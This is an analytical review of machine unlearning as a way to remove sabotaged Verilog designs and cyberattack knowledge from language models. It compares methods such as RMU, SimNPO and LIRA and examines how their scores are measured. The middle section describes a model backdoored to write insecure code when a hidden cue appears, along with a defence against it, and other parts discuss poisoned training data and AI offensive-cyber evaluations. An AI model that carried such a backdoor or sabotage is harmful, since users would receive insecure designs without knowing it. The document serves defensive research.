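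The unlearning method RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr 7B, an open-weight model, from 44.0% to 28.2% on four-option questions about cyberattacks, where guessing gives 25%. On a broad test of academic knowledge, also with four options per question, accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the score on that test's questions about ordinary computer security dropped sharply.

The retain set helps explain this loss. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which did little to preserve the model's knowledge of security during training. They had also prepared a retain set on cybersecurity, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, since the model could relearn the unwanted knowledge from similar material. This is a problem for Verilog, because the designs that would best preserve a model's ability to write ordinary circuits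 are also the ones that most resemble the sabotaged designs. Liang and colleagues address this problem with a method for preserving Verilog syntax.

### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues' main measure of forgetting is the overlap score, ROUGE-L recall. To calculate it, a program finds the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the reference text $y$ and the model's answer $\hat{y}$, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the reference:

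$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{LCS}(y,\hat{y})}{|y|}.$$

The overlap score measures only how much of a particular text the model reproduces. Suppose the malicious reference is the line `assign sum = a - b;` and the unlearned model correctly writes `assign sum = a + b;`. Six of the seven tokens match, so the overlap is 86% even though the sabotage is gone. A version of the score that ignored symbols would give 100%. But an equally sabotaged circuit with renamed wires would score much lower.

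The memorisation score is based on the probabilities that the model assigns to a text's tokens. Its simpler form, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Even these tokens tend to have fairly high probabilities in text the model was trained on, whereas other text usually contains a few very unlikely tokens. Min-K%++ also adjusts for how the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens at each position, since some positions are hard to predict in any text.

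Wang and colleagues publish both forms as percentages, although an average log-probability can never be above zero. The percentages make sense if they come from comparing pairs of items, one from the forget set and one that the model never trained on. Each percentage would then show how often the item from the forget set scores as more familiar, and 50% would mean that the score does no better than guessing.

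On this reading, a memorisation score of 0% means that the forgotten designs always look less familiar to the model than designs it has never seen. This identifies them as reliably as a score of 100% would, so 0% is not perfect forgetting. After three epochs of SimNPO, the model's memorisation score on the malicious designs was 0%, against 38% for the clean model, and its overlap score was 67.5%, against 74%. The forgetting had therefore gone much too far by the memorisation score but only slightly too far by the overlap score.

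The clean model had trained on neither the malicious examples nor the comparison items, so it should have scored about 50% if familiarity were the only difference between the two groups of designs. It scored 38%, so the groups must also differ in some other way. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that results based on Min-K% can depend heavily on which texts a tester compares and can vary between random samples.

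PrivLeak, a measure from *MUSE*, compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. Let $A$ be the share of pairs in which the item from the forget set looks less familiar than the unseen item. Then, with the usual multiplication by 100,

$$\text{PrivLeak} = 100\times\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

A value near zero means the unlearned model reveals no more than the retrained one. A large negative value indicates too little forgetting, and a large positive value indicates too much.

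The published PrivLeak values for malicious hardware do not follow this definition. The clean model should score zero if it serves as the retrained model, but Wang and colleagues give it −10.43. In their table, 12 of the 15 PrivLeak values equal 100 minus twice the model's Min-K% percentage, to within 0.01. The formula gives this result when the retrained score is exactly 50%, so they appear to have compared the models with random guessing rather than with a retrained model. By the same rule, the unlearned model for malicious designs should score 8.46, but the table gives 84.60, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. Unlike 8.46, a score of 84.60 would suggest extreme over-forgetting.

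The overlap score, the memorisation score and PrivLeak do not test whether a malicious circuit design would work, or whether the model could write a different one that would. One could measure the remaining danger directly by simulating the circuits the model writes after unlearning and counting how many still contain the sabotage.

Pass@k does involve running the designs, but on harmless problems. If each attempt at a problem independently has a probability $p$ of passing the tests, then

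$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose unlearning halves $p$ from 40% to 20%. Pass@1 also halves, but Pass@10 falls only from 99% to 89%, so Pass@10 greatly understates the decline for an engineer who uses the first answer. Pass@k also doesn't measure security, which is why Mankali and colleagues' poisoned models could still score highly.

All four scores measure a model's current behaviour. Shankar and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks detect suppressed behaviour well but cannot show that the underlying knowledge is gone. Relearning tests check for remaining knowledge more directly by briefly retraining the model and measuring what returns.

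### How the forget data change what is lost

Two forget sets on the same subject can damage a model in very different ways. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five forget sets on cybersecurity by applying RMU to Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, with Wikitext as the retain set each time. Specialists selected the texts in one forget set. Researchers built another, CTFTime, by scraping relevant sources and filtering the results by length or keywords. Zhu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to make the other three. It wrote textbook chapters for one, listed key facts for another and picked relevant passages from large text collections for the third.

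| Forget set | Questions on cyberattacks | Maths problems | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.5% | 50.2% | 59.6% |
| Selected by specialists | 24.4% | 48.2% | 59.7% |
| CTFTime | 27.0% | 4.5% | 59.7% |
| Synthetic textbook | 24.4% | 48.7% | 59.7% |
| Synthetic list of facts | 23.0% | 49.6% | 59.8% |
| Passages picked by a model | 26.6% | 29.0% | 59.6% |

Unlearning with each of the five forget sets brought the score on cyberattacks close to the 25% expected from guessing. With CTFTime, the model also lost almost all of its ability to solve maths problems, while with the specialists' set its maths score fell by only two percentage points. The score for general knowledge hardly changed in any of the tests, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage. Zhu and colleagues had searched for good settings for each forget set and averaged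 the best three, so careless tuning is an unlikely explanation. The scraped texts may have contained a lot of step-by-step reasoning or other material unrelated to attacks, and RMU would disrupt the model's handling of that as well.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied RMU to Llama 3 8B. Its maths score fell from 75.3% to 1.8% with CTFTime, 51.8% with the specialists' set and 71.5% with the synthetic textbook. But the specialists' set did more damage than CTFTime when they used a different unlearning method, representation rerouting, on Mistral. The maths score was then 3.7% with the specialists' set, 21.9% with CTFTime and 47.7% with the textbook. Because a forget set that works well with one method can ruin a model with another, developers need to test the combination they plan to use.

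The questions on cyberattacks were multiple-choice, and a model that can no longer pick the right answer about an attack might still be able to write the code for it, or the reverse. The risk of damaging harmless abilities is probably at least as great for hardware, because each sabotaged design in a forget set is mostly ordinary Verilog. Tests of an unlearned hardware model should therefore cover several kinds of harmless work, including some that seem unrelated to the forget set.

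## The case that malicious designs can be selectively forgotten

Wang and colleagues, most of them at New York University, present unlearning as a practical remedy for developers who discover bad data after training. In their view, nobody can fully clean a training set beforehand, and retraining costs too much. Unlearning is applied to the finished model, and they argue that it can remove the harmful part while keeping the model's other skills.

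They tried the same procedure on four kinds of unwanted data: benchmark problems that inflate a model's test scores, public designs whose owners might want to withdraw them, confidential in-house circuits and malicious designs. One appeal of the approach is that a developer could use it whenever any of these problems was discovered. It seems plausible for malicious designs because a poisoned model has also seen many harmless circuits, so weakening the influence of a few hundred malicious examples might be enough for it to produce normal designs again.

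### The experiment with 835 sabotaged designs

Wang and colleagues took the malicious designs from Mankali and colleagues' work on poisoned hardware data, and the public data from RTL-Coder, a set of English requests and matching Verilog. After three epochs of fine-tuning on both, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised the malicious designs almost completely. Its answers reproduced 94.3% of the designs' text, and its memorisation score was 99.2%.

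Wang and colleagues then applied each of the six unlearning methods for up to three epochs. The table lists the scores they report, and the last column compares each method's overlap score with the clean model's.

| Model | Overlap score | Memorisation score | Overlap compared with the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 94.3% | 99.2% | 20.0 points higher |
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 10.3% | 71.5 points lower |
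| Gradient difference | 2.8% | 0.0% | 71.5 points lower |
| Preference optimisation | 3.4% | 28% to 52% | 70.9 points lower |
| NPO | 42.8% | 47.3% | 31.5 points lower |
| RMU | 8.5% | 2.6% | 65.8 points lower |
| SimNPO | 67.5% | 0.0% | 6.8 points lower |
| Clean model | 74.3% | 38.4% | – |

The two scores in each row do not always come from the same epoch. Gradient ascent, for instance, brought the overlap down to 2.8% after one epoch, but its memorisation score took three epochs to reach 10.3%. Preference optimisation reached 3.4% early and then fluctuated.

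All six methods made the model much less likely to reproduce the malicious designs, which is the main evidence for unlearning. After five of them, however, its overlap score was further from the clean model's than it had been after poisoning. Benign circuits share most of their text with sabotaged ones, so a model that scores 2.8% has almost certainly stopped writing usable Verilog for these requests. Gradient difference also trained on the retain set, but this did not prevent the collapse. The retain examples train the model to give good answers to their own requests but do not penalize nonsense answers to the others.

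NPO's memorisation score fell and then rose again to 47.3%. Wang and colleagues interpret this rebound as a sign that the forgetting might be reversible. However, a score near 50% means that the model responds to the malicious designs about as it does to designs it was not trained on, and a lower score is a sign of too much forgetting. The rebound might therefore mean that the excess forgetting was wearing off. A relearning test could help decide between the two explanations. NPO's final score was only 9 points above the clean model's, whereas SimNPO's was 38 points below it.

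### Why SimNPO is both unsuitable and the best choice

For malicious designs, Wang and colleagues call gradient ascent and gradient difference the best methods for complete removal and RMU the best compromise. They consider SimNPO less suitable because its forgetting is incomplete. But when they later choose one method for each kind of data, they choose SimNPO for the malicious designs.

The two judgements use different targets. In the criticism of SimNPO, the ideal overlap is zero, so a final score of 67.5% looks like a failure. In the later choice, the ideal is to match the clean model, so a score near 74% is a success and 2.8% is far off. Matching the clean model is the better target for a poisoned model, because a customer who asks for an adder still wants the model to produce one.

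To choose among the methods, Wang and colleagues treated each model's scores as coordinates and measured the distance to the clean model:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i - s_i^{\text{clean}})^2}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score on measure $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that measure. They gave the overlap score extra weight. SimNPO came closest after a single epoch, with these scores:

| Measure | Clean model | Poisoned model | After one epoch of SimNPO |
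|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability per token | 48.02% | 79.05% | 41.39% |
| Overlap score | 74.33% | 94.33% | 72.48% |
| Min-K% | 55.21% | 99.97% | 45.77% |
| Memorisation score (Min-K%++) | 38.42% | 99.19% | 26.66% |
| PrivLeak | −10.43 | −99.94 | 84.60 |

With equal weights on the first four measures, the poisoned model is 84 points away from the clean one, and the unlearned model is 17 points away. The remaining distance comes from forgetting slightly too much. On the overlap score, SimNPO moved the model past the clean one by 9% of the gap between the poisoned and clean models. On the other three measures, it went past by about 20% of the gap.

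The PrivLeak value of 84.60 is probably a misprint for 8.46, which is about 19 points from the clean model's value. If 84.60 is correct, it contradicts this conclusion.

More training made the match worse. SimNPO's memorisation score was zero by the second epoch, and the overlap score eventually fell to 67.5%. Wang and colleagues write that three epochs are sufficient for unlearning malicious code, but their own comparison supports stopping after one.

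The malicious designs were also a favourable case for unlearning. Adding them to the training data raised the model's overlap score by 20 points, twice the average for the five datasets in the study, so there was a large and distinct effect to undo. Adding the public designs that owners might withdraw changed it by less than 3 points. Wang and colleagues selected one epoch of RMU for those designs because it closely matched the clean model's overlap score, but it lowered the memorisation score only from 81.8% to 80.4%, compared with 60.6% for the clean model. The selected method therefore did not always make the model forget much. With the malicious designs, every measure except the doubtful PrivLeak value reached the clean model's level.

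A developer could not have predicted the best method or the right amount of training from results on the other datasets. Three epochs of SimNPO lowered the overlap only to 67.5% on the malicious designs, but to 0.8% on the in-house circuits, where the clean model scored 37.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that preference-based methods, such as NPO and SimNPO, suit data that are hard to find in public, which would include both of these sets, but this is still a guess with so few datasets.

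Liang and colleagues try to reduce this sensitivity with a method designed for hardware code. It excludes what they call structural tokens from the forgetting, so that the model does not unlearn the text every Verilog file needs along with the malicious design. They say that this removes unwanted material without harming the model's ability to write code. The approach fits the problem, but it depends on distinguishing structural code from malicious code, and in the adder example the only malicious part is one arithmetic symbol.

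### What a match with the clean model leaves open

Even a close match does not show that the sabotage is gone. Suppose a malicious design is 100 tokens long and the harmful change takes up five. A model that reproduced everything except the harmful change would still score 95%, about the same as the poisoned model in the experiment. The 20-point difference between the poisoned and clean models must therefore come mostly from other memorised details, such as the names of wires and the order of statements. SimNPO lowered the overlap score by an equivalent amount, but the sabotage could have survived in some answers or disappeared from all of them without changing the score much.

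Wang and colleagues measured forgetting on the same 835 designs they used for unlearning. They did not publish scores for similar malicious designs outside the forget set, which would show whether the forgetting spread. They also had close to ideal conditions, with a complete list of the bad examples and the public data the model had originally trained on. A company that finds some poisoned files in its collection may have missed others. Li and colleagues, who developed RMU, cite research in which existing unlearning methods struggled when given only part of the relevant training data.

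The published tests of harmless design work used models that had unlearned benchmark problems, so they do not show how well the model that unlearned the malicious designs could still write ordinary circuits.

The largest gap concerns deliberate misuse, because Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model could still write a malicious design when asked for one. They removed malicious examples that they had just put in, so the experiment is good evidence that unlearning can reverse much of a recent, known change to a model. It provides little evidence about abilities the model had before it saw the 835 designs, or about how much of its harmful ability came from those designs.

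### Removing knowledge about cyberattacks

Experiments on software come closer to the problem of deliberate misuse, because researchers have tried to remove knowledge that models acquired in ordinary training. Li and colleagues argued for this approach in 2024 on the grounds that a model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the knowledge, so a user who gets around the refusal can obtain it. If the knowledge were removed, the model could give that user little help even when it complied.

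Li and colleagues tested this with WMDP-Cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. More than 60% concern finding weaknesses in software and preparing attacks, and others cover breaking into a system and keeping control of it. The forget set was a separate collection of GitHub passages. Another language model rated how much practical detail about attacks each passage contained, and Li and colleagues kept only passages rated at least 9 out of 10. Since the forget set did not include the questions, a lower score on the questions would show that the forgetting had spread to related material, which the hardware experiment could not show.

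RMU lowered the scores of all three models close to the 25% expected from guessing:

| Model | Cyberattack questions, before and after | General knowledge, before and after | Ordinary computer security, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 65% → 45% |
| Yi 34B | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 84% → 46% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 80% → 58% |

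RMU removed about four-fifths of the models' measured knowledge of attacks, counting only the part of each score above guessing, and lowered their general knowledge scores by at most two points. Three other unlearning methods did worse on Zephyr, which still scored between 35.0% and 39.5% on the cyberattack questions and lost 7 to 17 points on general knowledge. Two of these methods also nearly destroyed its ability to hold a conversation.

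Li and colleagues also tested whether the models still contained the answers without expressing them. They trained a simple classifier to pick the right answer to a question from the model's internal activations, and it did only slightly better than guessing. This supports the view that RMU does more than suppress a model's answers. However, a more complex classifier might have done better, and fine-tuning on the forget set restored the lost performance.

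The column on ordinary computer security is the main evidence against calling the result selective. Yi lost 38 points there, nearly twice its loss on the questions about attacks. Defenders need much of this ordinary security knowledge, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removed too much. The models also date from late 2023, and none scored above 52% on the attack questions before unlearning, so RMU had less to remove than it would in a more knowledgeable model.

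In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) present LIRA, a more recent method that aims to be more precise. LIRA trains the model to represent a question about attacks the same way as a harmless one, so that the later layers operate as usual. RMU instead pushes activations towards a meaningless target.

The version of LIRA for unlearning alternates between two steps. In one, a classifier learns to recognise from the model's activations whether a question belongs to the subject it should forget. In the other, the classifier stays fixed, and training changes the model's middle layers to lower

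$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M} c_\phi\big(g_\theta(m)\big).$$

$M$ is the set of questions about attacks, $g_\theta(m)$ is the model's activations for question $m$, and $c_\phi$ is the classifier's estimated probability that the question is about attacks. A retain loss discourages changes to the model's output on harmless questions. The classifier then trains again on the altered model to detect any remaining difference, and the cycle repeats.

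On WMDP-Cyber, LIRA lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, from 58% to 37%. This is further from 25% than RMU's results on the older models, but 25% may be the wrong target. Easley and Farquhar read 128 of the questions and judged that 20 were harmless, including one about which program compresses files. A model that guessed on the dangerous questions and kept its usual accuracy on the harmless ones would score

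$$\frac{0.25\times108+0.58\times20}{128}\approx 30\%.$$

If it answered all the harmless questions correctly, it would score 37%. Easley and Farquhar treat this range as the target, and LIRA scored at the top of it. They stopped training once accuracy fell below 38%, so the final score partly depends on where they chose to stop.

The researchers compared LIRA with RMU and gradient difference on the same model. They also asked the model open-ended questions and measured how much the average loss per token rose on the answers it should have forgotten.

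| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Change in accuracy on cyberattack questions | Rise in loss on answers to forget | Rise in loss on harmless computing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −21.2 points | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| RMU | −24.0 points | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | −1.1 points | 35.5 | 1.9 |

RMU did slightly better than LIRA on the multiple-choice questions, but LIRA made the model much less likely to write out the forgotten answers, perhaps because the model responded as if to a different question. A 1.7 rise in loss divides the typical probability of each token by about 5, and a 5.4 rise divides it by more than 200. On Llama 3.1 8B, the base model in the hardware experiment, LIRA lowered accuracy by 22.2 points and RMU by 18.7.

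The harmless answers in the last column are about general computing, so they test knowledge close to what the model had to forget. Easley and Farquhar argue that broad tests of general knowledge are too easy for an unlearning method to pass. LIRA's zero is therefore better evidence of selective forgetting than an unchanged general-knowledge score. However, it measures loss on written answers, whereas RMU's poor result in 2024 was on computer-security questions.

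The gradient difference result also matters for hardware. After training with this method, Gemma was extremely unlikely to write the answers it was trained to forget, but it could still pick the right ones almost as often as before. Judged only by its text, the model would have seemed to have forgotten almost everything. Gradient difference also produced some of the lowest scores in the hardware experiment, but Wang and colleagues had no equivalent test of what the model still knew.

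Easley and Farquhar say that LIRA may only prevent the model from expressing knowledge, without erasing it, and that the method does not stop someone who can fine-tune the model afterwards.

### Removing a backdoor without the malicious examples

A design house that downloads a poisoned model has no list of malicious examples, so it cannot build the forget set that Wang and colleagues relied on. Easley and Farquhar tested an approach that does not need one. They fine-tuned a model to normally write secure code but write insecure code when its instructions contained a certain cue, and they made this backdoor resistant to ordinary safety training. The defender knew what kind of harm to expect but not the cue.

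The defender first gives the model a second, artificial backdoor that causes the same kind of harm as the attacker's. Training then alternates between two steps. One updates the middle layers so that the model treats requests with the artificial cue like ordinary ones. The other updates the early layers to search for new internal routes to the insecure code, which the middle layers are then trained to block. If the search is broad enough, it also covers the route used by the attacker's cue.

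After about 2,000 examples, the procedure lowered the rate of insecure code on Gemma 2 9B by 73 percentage points, to about the level of the same model without the cue. The loss on ordinary code did not change, and the general knowledge score fell by 0.9 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the procedure lowered the rate of insecure code by 63 points. LIRA without the search lowered the rate by only 5 points on Gemma, and gradient difference did not lower it.

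The test covered 32 JavaScript problems, and the defender had trained only on other programming languages, so the repair carried over to a new language. Another language model judged the answers by whether the code tried to avoid a particular weakness, which is a lower standard than being secure. The repair was also less selective on a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, where it reduced insecure code by 45 points and general knowledge by 5.

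This is the closest software equivalent to the poisoned hardware model, and it addresses the most serious practical objection to unlearning, which is that it needs a list of bad examples. To apply it to Verilog, the defender would have to anticipate the kinds of sabotage that matter. Insecure code often falls into well-known categories, but hardware sabotage can take forms with little in common, such as a slow adder and a memory that corrupts data under rare conditions.

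## The case that most misuse ability is ordinary coding skill

Wang and colleagues removed sabotaged designs that they had just added to a model, and Easley and Farquhar removed a backdoor that they had just built. Deliberate misuse is different because a user who asks for malware draws on everything the model knows about programming, most of which came from harmless code. Critics of unlearning conclude that even a perfect method could remove little without also ruining the model for honest work.

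Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* that even retraining on a cleaned dataset could not remove a harmful ability, because such abilities often emerge from a diffuse combination of training signals. They state this as a premise and do not test it.

### Facts and skills

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Fabien Roger, 2024) distinguishes facts from skills. The year of an event is a fact, and so is a known weakness in a particular program. Writing a recursive function, one that calls itself, is a skill. Facts are easier to test because a researcher can check them one at a time.

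Roger thinks a developer could in principle remove a skill from a model by making it forget the knowledge that the skill requires, such as Python's syntax or the patterns used to write recursive functions. But honest users would lose the skill too. Ransomware and backup tools, for example, both often use recursion to search every folder on a disk.

To test whether unlearning removes facts, Roger and his co-author Aghyad Deeb first removed two kinds of questions from WMDP, the collection that includes WMDP-Cyber. They took out skill-based questions and duplicate questions about the same fact, because training a model on some of these could have helped it answer the rest. A falling score on the full benchmark may therefore reflect both lost facts and weakened skills.

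Roger thinks two kinds of ability cannot be removed. The first is using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. A model that is allowed to help students with capture-the-flag contests, in which they break into practice systems to find hidden text, can also help criminals with real attacks. The second is working out missing information, or learning it from something the user pastes into the request. Roger expects this second kind to grow as models improve.

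One reader replied that distinguishing students from criminals is a problem for security and authentication, not AI. Roger answered that a company can almost never know whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker.

*Critique of machine unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that dangerous capabilities are almost always dual-use. To write secure code, for example, a model probably needs to understand deeply how code can fail. The post also gives a logical argument about a model that knows facts A and B, which together imply C, and a developer who wants it to forget only C.

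In programming, A might be that a program reserves room for a 20-letter name, and B that the programming language does not check whether a name fits. Together they imply C, that a longer name will spill into neighbouring memory, which is one of the oldest kinds of security flaw. The developer could remove A or B from the model, but honest programmers need both. Removing the model's ability to draw conclusions would make it useless. The remaining option is to block only the inference from A and B to C. According to the post, this is unreliable because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so a narrow exception would probably be easy to get around or would damage other reasoning.

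This argument is weaker when the model must reason through many steps. Models make mistakes, as the post acknowledges, and a model that has to derive ten things it once remembered will get some of them wrong. The post also accepts that unlearning can work on rare facts and on clusters of facts with few connections to other knowledge. So the disagreement is partly about how much attack knowledge is rare or isolated.

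In another reply to Roger, a commenter gives a reason to doubt that skills are harder to unlearn than facts. Research on the internal workings of models suggests that they store arbitrary facts differently from skills. The commenter writes that researchers have found and edited the circuitry behind a skill in a few cases, but have not managed to interpret the circuitry for large collections of unrelated facts. A skill might therefore be easier to locate than a fact, but this would help only if attackers needed the skill and other users did not.

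### Where recent models got their cyber ability

Some of the best evidence for this view came from Anthropic in 2026. It gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in software repositories and graded the results by severity. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 caused many crashes in the two lowest tiers but only one each in tier 3. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached tier 5 by taking full control of ten fully updated programs.

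Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software vulnerabilities. It attributes this ability to the model's general progress in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing them. If that account is correct, there was no separate attack training for a developer to undo.

This account comes from the developer and does not rule out that malware in public code also contributed. Anthropic says the cyber abilities of earlier Claude models were by-products of building generally useful assistants, but that for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it assigned researchers to deliberately train the model to be better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's own reasoning, such training could also improve attacks. To separate these influences, a developer would have to train a comparable model without the security material.

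Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Similar results from separate developers could be explained by general progress, though both companies may also have trained their models on security work.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. An attack on its simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

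AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

Cooling Tower is a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections on ordinary office computing, so its failure is weak evidence of how much it knew about industrial systems.

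Performance on the simulated networks kept improving as AISI let the models generate more text, up to 100 million tokens per attempt. This suggests that persistence matters a great deal, and persistence is a general ability. A model that can keep track of a long task, notice a failed step and try something else will be better at both building a website and attacking a network.

Models' cyber and general software abilities have recently improved at similar rates, which is also weak evidence that most misuse ability is ordinary coding skill. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, using figures from METR, a research organisation that runs similar tests. However, AISI's own cyber estimate had been 8 months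 as recently as November 2025, so the match depends on the date of the estimate, and two abilities can also improve at the same rate for different reasons.

The simulated networks may also make specialised knowledge look less important than it is. They had no active defenders, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and it began with access to the network. Avoiding detection is among the parts of an attack most likely to need knowledge that ordinary programmers lack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

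Attackers may not need specialised knowledge from the model. Schneier on Security's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete multistage attacks on a minority of test networks with standard open-source tools, whereas earlier models had needed a custom toolkit. A model that can run publicly available tools benefits from the knowledge built into them, which unlearning does not remove.

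### The share that malicious examples add

People who say that unlearning can remove "most" or "little" of the danger need a way to measure the whole. With the hardware experiment by Wang and colleagues, one can compare the model trained on sabotaged designs with the clean one. For a score $S$,

$$\text{share added}=\frac{S_{\text{poisoned}}-S_{\text{clean}}}{S_{\text{poisoned}}}.$$

The overlap score was 94.33% for the poisoned model and 74.33% for the clean one, so the malicious examples added 20 points, or about 21% of the poisoned model's score. Their share is larger when measured by average probability per token, which was 79.05% for the poisoned model and 48.02% for the clean one. The difference of 31 points is about 39% of the poisoned model's figure.

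The choice of denominator matters even more. The clean model failed to reproduce 25.67% of the text, and the malicious examples supplied 20 points of that, or 78%. The same two scores can therefore be used to argue that the examples contributed little, by quoting 21%, or a lot, by quoting 78%.

The clean model's scores on other kinds of designs are more informative. Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on two benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM, and on public and confidential circuits. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to their overlap scores.

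| Designs added in fine-tuning | Overlap, clean model | Overlap after adding them | Share added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious designs | 74.3% | 94.3% | 21% |
| VerilogEval | 70.2% | 84.5% | 17% |
| RTLLM | 58.5% | 65.1% | 10% |
| Confidential in-house circuits | 37.9% | 45.1% | 16% |
| Public designs from GitHub | 37.0% | 39.7% | 7% |

The clean model reproduced more of the malicious designs than of any other set, although it had not trained on them in this experiment. By this measure, the malicious designs were closer to ordinary Verilog than a company's own circuits were, as one would expect if malicious hardware is mostly ordinary engineering. But many of the sabotaged designs were versions of familiar circuits such as memories and adders, and the in-house circuits were unusually complex. The model might reproduce less of the Trojans in a large commercial chip. The overlap score also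 doesn't show whether the 74% that the clean model reproduced included the sabotage itself.

Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues added the malicious designs themselves, late in training. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) argues that such experiments do not reflect a deployed model, in which the material to forget is entangled with existing knowledge in complex ways. The 21% is what one batch of 835 designs contributed to one model.

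### The share that unlearning removes

A multiple-choice test allows a different calculation, which starts from what the model knows before unlearning. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. With four options per question, its accuracy will be

$$k+\frac{1-k}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{\text{accuracy}-25\%}{75\%}.$$

The share of this knowledge that unlearning removes is then

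$$\text{share removed}=\frac{\text{before}-\text{after}}{\text{before}-25}.$$

When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr 7B, its accuracy on WMDP-Cyber fell from 44.0% to 28.2%. It lost 15.8 of its 19.0 percentage points above chance, or 83%. By the same model of guessing, Zephyr knew the answers to only about 25% of the questions before unlearning and 4% afterwards, so RMU removed most of a fairly small amount of knowledge.

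The next table adds the other WMDP-Cyber results and those of Lang and colleagues, who applied RMU to two models and used their own test, UNCD-Cyber.

| Model and method | Test | Before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | WMDP-Cyber | 44.0% | 28.2% | 83% |
| Yi 34B, RMU | WMDP-Cyber | 49.7% | 29.0% | 84% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, RMU | WMDP-Cyber | 52.0% | 30.8% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, LIRA | WMDP-Cyber | 58% | 37% | 64% |
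| Mistral 7B, RMU | UNCD-Cyber | 58.9% | 48.9% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | UNCD-Cyber | 62.0% | 58.7% | 9% |

RMU removed about four-fifths of the measured knowledge in one set of experiments and as little as 9% in another. The models, tests, forget sets and settings all differed, so each figure measures how well one unlearning procedure worked on one set of questions, not a fixed property of cyber ability.

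The assumed minimum of 25% can also be misleading. Easley and Farquhar judged that some WMDP-Cyber questions are harmless, and put the right target between 30% and 37%. By this formula, LIRA removes 64% of the dangerous knowledge if the minimum is 25%, 75% if it is 30%, and 100% if it is 37%.

A single score can hide which parts of a model's knowledge remain after unlearning. Lang and colleagues therefore developed UNCD, which adapts a technique teachers use to work out which topics a student has mastered. They divided cyberattacks into 13 areas from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 34,000 questions, and seven doctoral students checked them. A statistical model then estimated each language model's mastery of each area from its right and wrong answers.

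Lang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using reports on real attacks as the forget set. Gradient difference cut Llama's score on the attack questions from 61.96% to 16.81%, but the model kept some proficiency, as measured by UNCD, in "collection", or gathering data from a breached system. After NPO with a retain loss, Llama scored 50.10%, and its mastery of "reconnaissance", or finding out about a target, hardly changed.

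Two other variants, both designed to keep the model's output on harmless text close to the original, left Llama with similar scores of 56.27% and 57.39%. The variant that used gradient ascent mainly affected one area, while the one that used NPO weakened several. A developer who looked only at the scores would have missed this difference.

These findings depend on how far one trusts the estimates. Average mastery across all areas had a correlation of 0.93 with plain accuracy, so UNCD's main contribution is the breakdown by area. The result for gradient difference is especially hard to interpret because its score of 16.81% is worse than guessing, so the formula gives an impossible 122% for the share removed. The model may simply have stopped answering in the required form. Someone would have to give it a "collection" task to find out whether it could still help with one.

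In UNCD, scores on attacks and scores on ordinary computer science had a correlation of 0.97 across the unlearning methods and models. This could be because the two kinds of knowledge are inseparable, but it could also be because some of the methods were so crude that they damaged everything. NPO with a retain loss lowered Llama's score on attacks by 12 points and its score on computer science by only 2, so at least some knowledge of attacks can be removed without losing much else.

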